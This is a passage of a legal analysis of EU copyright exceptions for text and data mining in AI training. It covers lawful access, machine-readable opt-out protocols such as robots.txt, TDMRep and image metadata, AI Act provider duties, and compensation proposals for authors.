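Content that someone else has posted without permission is the most difficult case. Margoni discussed it in *Saving research*, a post he wrote alone for the Kluwer Copyright Blog in December 2023. He argued that lawful access should depend on the researcher's behaviour, not on whether the source is lawful. A researcher who gets round a paywall, a technical lock or a valid contractual limit arguably lacks lawful access, but one who downloads an article from an open website has it, even if uploading the article infringed copyright.

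Margoni's reasons are partly practical. If every source had to be lawful, researchers would have to check every item they download from the web. A more lenient rule, taken from the Court's decisions on hyperlinks, would protect them until they learned that a source was unlawful, but they would then have to remove the material. Researchers can delete a link or a photograph, but removing what a model has learned from a work is extremely costly or impossible, so they might have to retrain the model after each complaint.

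He called this view "perhaps unconventional" and limited it to Article 3, because Recital 18 uses different words for Article 4 and may require a lawful source. Sganga and colleagues took much the same position in 2025, recommending that lawful access under Article 3 focus on what the researcher does.

The 2026 summary is more cautious. It opposes "disproportionate source-verification obligations" for research organisations, which suggests some duty to check may remain. Synodinou and Vrakas would treat freely available content as lawful by default but exclude obviously illegal sources, such as pirated e-book collections on the dark web. This compromise has a better chance in court than Margoni's original argument, because it is easier to reconcile with *ACI Adam* and still spares researchers from checking every page.

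### Can companies use Article 3 to avoid a reservation?

Critics of Article 3 feared that companies would get round reservations by having research organisations do the copying. Sganga and colleagues call this danger "fictitious", because a company that wants to use a dataset made under Article 3 needs a licence for any reserved works in it.

This is legally convincing. LAION's dataset, for example, contains no pictures, so a company that wants them must download them itself and needs its own exception or licence. But Sganga and colleagues go too far when they say that national rulings have proved the point, because the Hamburg courts decided only whether LAION's own download was lawful.

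Trained models are a more promising route for companies. If a university trains a model on reserved works under Article 3 and publishes it, a company can use the model without copying the works, unless the model itself contains parts of them. Under the directive, an organisation does not qualify as a research organisation if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. That excludes a laboratory that a company controls for its own benefit, but it does not stop a company from using a model that a university has released to everyone.

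## Honouring and enforcing reservations when the web is crawled for AI training

Suppose the photographer from the earlier example has made a valid reservation for a picture on her website. Common Crawl's crawler copies her page into its archive. A dataset maker such as LAION finds the picture's address and caption there and adds them to a list, along with the address of a blogger's copy. A year later an AI company uses the list to download the picture and trains a model on it.

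None of them contacts the photographer, so they learn of her reservation only if their software finds a signal. The European Copyright Society, in the 2025 opinion that Margoni helped to draft, wants the EU to clarify which technologies count as signals, who may opt out, whether an opt-out can come after the mining, and whether it applies to the source or to the work.

### Which technologies count

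Robots.txt identifies crawlers by name and has no general setting against generative AI. A photographer who wants to stay visible in search engines therefore has to list the AI crawlers one by one, according to IPTC's *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practice Recommendations* (2025), a guide from the news media's technical standards body. She will miss any crawler she has not heard of. Compliance is also voluntary, and many publishers told the IPTC that some AI crawlers ignore the file.

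The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) addresses all miners at once. The photographer puts a small file at a fixed address on her site that lists parts of the site, each marked 1 if she reserves mining and 0 if she does not. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, created the protocol. The group's slide deck, *TDM Reservation Protocol*, lists major newspapers and academic publishers among its users, but notes that people see it as all or nothing, with no allowance for the needs of search engines. The file stays on her server, so it does not protect the blogger's copy.

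The IPTC's photo metadata standard has a "Data Mining" field that is stored inside the image file, so a reservation can stay with the image when it is copied. The field's values include full permission and a ban on generative AI training only. But websites often strip metadata when they process images. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology-industry blog, adds that anyone can alter the field and that nothing in it proves who owns the copyright. A crawler also has to copy at least part of the image file before it can read the field.

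A registry could cover pictures that have lost their metadata. Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that a study for the European Commission backed an EU registry based on digital fingerprints, which are codes calculated from a work's content. A fingerprint can still identify a picture that has been renamed, converted to another format or copied almost exactly, so a developer could calculate one for each picture in a dataset and look it up. But the registry might miss a heavily cropped picture, and it would not settle who owns a work.

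Rightsholders who doubt that crawlers will respect any signal can block them with a firewall. The IPTC recommends this, but warns that publishers must keep track of new crawlers and may lose search traffic. A block may also carry more legal weight than a signal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Advocate General Szpunar treats getting around a paywall or a block on bots as one way a chatbot can infringe press publishers' rights.

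### What websites use

Lawenda's crawl of five countries' websites is the best evidence of which signals websites choose. Lawenda fetched each site's robots.txt, home page, TDMRep file and two newer files meant for AI systems, then compared the robots.txt file with known templates to see whether a platform had written it. Because Common Crawl's lists are incomplete, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry.

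Across the five lists, 45,837 sites opted out, or 1.3% of those reached. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt, either through rules for named crawlers or through Content Signals, a line that can refuse AI training while allowing search. At most 1.73% relied mainly on TDMRep. The study did not examine the contents of image files, so it does not measure how many carry their own reservation.

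Many of the robots.txt rules block only some of the crawlers that collect AI training data. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, 20% to 42% named only one company's crawlers. Only 18% to 53% blocked Common Crawl, which honours robots.txt and is the main source of web data for AI training. The rest blocked crawlers from one or more AI companies but still let Common Crawl copy their pages into an archive that those companies can use.

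In the Slovak sample, 4.78% of the sites missing from the list opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on it, which gives an idea of how much the lists undercount opt-outs.

### One standard or regular review?

The European Copyright Society wants the EU to identify which technologies count as valid opt-outs and to review them regularly, as Article 56(8) of the AI Act provides. It fears that one technical solution would otherwise become mandatory and shut out newer ones. Later events support this concern. A standard fixed in January 2025, when the Society gave its opinion, would have left out Content Signals, which Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, introduced eight months later. By October 2026, Content Signals made up 81% of the opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech list.

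A common standard would help developers, who cannot be sure they have checked every signal if each new one counts. Giuseppe Abbamonte, who heads media policy at the Commission, called the lack of a recognised protocol "the primary hurdle", according to Lexis+. Biga argues that an opt-out only works if the criteria for a valid one are clear, which in practice requires standardised reservations. A common standard would also help rightholders, to whom the IPTC currently recommends twelve separate measures.

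Paul Keller of Open Future wants a common vocabulary, so that terms such as "training" and "search" have the same meaning across protocols. Without one, developers have to guess which instruction a site's owner meant to prevail when, for example, the site reserves all mining through TDMRep but allows OpenAI's crawler in its robots.txt.

A shared vocabulary fits well with the society's position because it would do much of what a standard is meant to do and still leave room for new protocols. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been trying to agree on one, but this is difficult. By December 2025 its draft defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and neither was close to consensus.

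The Commission is trying to compile a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols. Its consultation ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 and started from the tools that the EU Intellectual Property Office had identified in a 2025 study (consultation text reproduced by Open Future, 2026). CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* explains that the Commission plans to review the list at least every two years, which is close to what the society asked for.

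Stakeholders met at a workshop on 2 June 2026, and the Commission published a summary soon afterwards, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). The Disruptive Competition Project reports that the Commission delayed a second workshop because they disagreed so widely. The Project objects that the Commission left out technology companies' trade associations, and it considers none of the seven solutions under discussion fit for purpose. It wants the Commission to support the Task Force's work on robots.txt instead. That would suit developers, because robots.txt leaves most of the work to website owners.

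The Commission had published no list by October 2026. A wider copyright consultation, which also covered AI, ran until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Creative Commons, the licensing organisation, complained in its response, *Key Issues* (2026), that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposed both a standard and an EU registry.

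### Who may opt out

A photographer may let her collecting society or agency reserve her rights for her. The European Copyright Society notes a growing number of "press-release-like" reservations, in which a collecting society, agency or publisher announces that it reserves the rights in everything it represents. The organisation may well have authority to do so, as GEMA does under its contracts.

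A crawler on the photographer's website will not find the announcement there. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, a developer who did read it would still need to know which authors, works and territories it covers, and where the works are online. An announcement without these details is therefore unlikely to qualify as a machine-readable reservation. The organisation could supply them, but a concern raised on the blog is that this would strengthen technology companies further by giving them even more information about creative works.

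The opposite problem arises when a website's host opts out without asking the site's owner. Lawenda found that 60% to 95% of a platform's sites opted out when the opt-out was on by default, but at most 2.1% did when owners had to switch it on. If a court held that a default does not express the rightholder's decision, most of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists would be invalid. The effect on the whole Slovak web would be smaller, because defaults produced only 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample.

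### Reservations made after the mining

The society asks whether a reservation made after the mining counts, but does not answer. Article 4 applies if the rightholder "has not" reserved the use, which most naturally refers to the moment of copying. If the photographer opts out in June, a copy that a company lawfully made in May remains lawful, and the company may keep it for as long as the mining requires.

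A company that uses LAION's list to download the picture after June is making a new copy. It cannot rely on what LAION found and has to respect a reservation the photographer added after LAION's visit.

Stored copies are harder to judge. Suppose the company trained one model in May and uses the stored picture to train another two years later. It could argue that Article 4 lets it keep the picture for mining in general. The photographer could reply that training the second model involves new copies and is a new use. Her argument seems better, at least if the two projects are unrelated, because the company's argument would let it store the whole web once and ignore every later reservation.

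Neither reading gets the picture out of the first model, so in practice a late reservation protects only against future training.

### Source or work

Robots.txt and TDMRep's website file are source-level reservations, since they apply to the place where a work is stored. A work-level reservation covers the work wherever someone has copied it. The European Copyright Society gives the example of an opt-out form on a developer's own website. Image metadata and fingerprint registries are also meant to work this way.

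If only source-level reservations count, a company may mine the blogger's copy of the photograph (assuming it has lawful access), even though the photographer has reserved her rights and never agreed to the reposting. If work-level reservations count, the company must somehow recognise her photograph on a site that displays no reservation.

The wording of Article 4(3) favours the photographer, since it refers to works whose use "their rightholders" have reserved, not to particular copies. But it also calls for reservations online to be machine-readable, and software that finds one copy cannot act on a signal placed somewhere else. A court could reconcile these two points by holding that a reservation covers every copy that a developer can identify with reasonable effort. A working registry would make many more copies identifiable in this way.

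The United Kingdom considered a similar "do not train" registry. Out-Law News reports that respondents to a government consultation thought it impossible for individuals and small firms to opt out across many platforms and copies. The government has shelved its plan for an exception with an opt-out.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Rightholders normally enforce copyright by suing, but the AI Act adds duties that public authorities enforce. Article 53(1)(c) requires model providers to have a policy for respecting reservations and complying with the rest of EU copyright law. Providers must identify reservations "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Both duties also apply to providers of open-source models.

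The European Copyright Society reads the first duty broadly, as requiring a provider to keep its policy up to date, follow it and publish it. It infers the duty to publish from the wording of Article 53(1). Point (a) requires providers to give documents only to authorities that request them, whereas point (c) contains no such limit. This inference is not very convincing, because point (d) expressly requires publication and point (c) does not.

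The society also wants the summary to cover how and when the provider respected opt-outs. That would help regulators more than the photographer, since a summary of billions of items is unlikely to show whether her picture was among them. Such evidence was also missing in *Like Company v Google*.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared for the Commission, is voluntary and more specific. Providers that sign it promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other protocols that standards organisations have adopted, or that are widely used and generally agreed at EU level. According to W3C's slides, AI providers therefore cannot ignore TDMRep. But TDMRep comes from a community group, which is not a formal standards process, so the claim will remain weak unless the Commission puts the protocol on its list.

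Signing the Code does not prove compliance with copyright law. Lawenda notes that reservations made by other appropriate means remain effective under the Code. A company could obey every robots.txt file and still infringe copyright by ignoring a valid reservation in a picture's metadata.

A provider that breaches its duties under the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives rightholders no claim for damages. The photographer can still sue for infringement under national copyright law, but she must find out about the copying and prove it.

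The society suggests looking at competition law, where an authority's finding against a company can lead to private claims for damages. This would help only if the regulator examined the use of particular works, because a finding that a provider had an inadequate policy would not show that the provider had copied her picture.

### Suppliers that do not make models

The company that trains a model may not have crawled the web itself. The society points out that organisations such as Common Crawl, which gathers pages, and LAION, which prepares datasets, may not be model providers. If they are not, the AI Act's duties on policies and summaries do not apply to them. Copyright law still applies, but LAION won its case in Hamburg under the research exception, so it did not need to respect a reservation.

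The society replies that a developer who downloads the pictures behind LAION's links needs its own legal basis, probably Article 4, or a contract if the rightholder has opted out. It considers this a proportionate balance between research and authors' rights.

This works well for a list of links, because the developer has to return to each website to download the content and can check for a reservation there. It works less well for an archive that already holds copies of the pages. A developer who downloads text from Common Crawl also makes a copy and needs the Article 4 exception, but the developer's software never visits the original sites, so it would have to look up their reservations separately. Lawenda's figures show that the developer cannot assume a page in the archive comes from a site that allows AI training.

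### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so EU copyright law does not normally govern copying on a server in the United States. But under Recital 106 of the AI Act, every provider that offers a model in the EU should respect reservations, wherever it trained the model. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage through lower copyright standards elsewhere.

The society doubts this is sound, because the recital arguably goes beyond the article it is supposed to explain. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", and a company that copies only in the United States may have no such law to comply with. But the same provision separately mentions reservations under Article 4(3), which a photographer can express wherever the copying takes place. One can also see the duty as a condition for selling a product in the EU, which is how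 the society describes the Act in general. On that view, the EU makes access to its market depend on how a company behaved abroad, without extending copyright there.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog warns that if other countries copied the rule, developers might have to train a separate model for each territory with different opt-outs, which would use far more energy. They could instead train one model that respects all the opt-outs, but it would have less training data.

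### Do opt-outs help authors earn money?

The Kluwer Copyright Blog points out that a reservation brings in no money by itself. It also objects that licences favour large rightholders, because negotiating with millions of individuals costs too much. An AI company can obtain a picture agency's whole catalogue in one contract, but has little reason to negotiate with a single photographer. Small languages and niche cultures may disappear from training data for the same reason.

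The society's proposals mainly help authors whose work is part of a larger collection. The society relies on Article 18 of the CDSM Directive, which entitles authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate remuneration when they license or transfer their rights. A publisher that opts out and then sells a licence for AI training should share the proceeds with its authors, and so should the producer of a database that an AI company licenses as a dataset.

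This does not help the photographer who owns her rights but receives no offer. The society acknowledges that even authors who get a share may receive very little, because each work is a tiny part of the training data. It therefore suggests that the EU and member states examine other forms of compensation, such as a residual right to payment, collective schemes or contributions to cultural funds. The later *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, which Margoni co-wrote, also warns that a licensing economy could leave creators' consent and revenue distribution unresolved.

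The blog goes further and proposes replacing individual licences with a levy. AI companies would pay collecting societies, which would distribute the money, and could then train on everything. This is a better answer to the problem of small rightholders, but the blog's claim that a levy would also solve all the other problems is too optimistic. Collecting societies would still need to know who made which work, and an unknown photographer might again receive almost nothing. Creative Commons proposes using a levy for a general fund that supports open information, without giving individual authors a right to payment.

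A levy that allows training on every work would also take away the photographer's power to refuse. That may be a good exchange if she mainly wants to be paid, since refusing earns her nothing now. But the opt-out is worth keeping, even if it never earns any money, for a photographer who doesn't want a machine to learn her style at any price.
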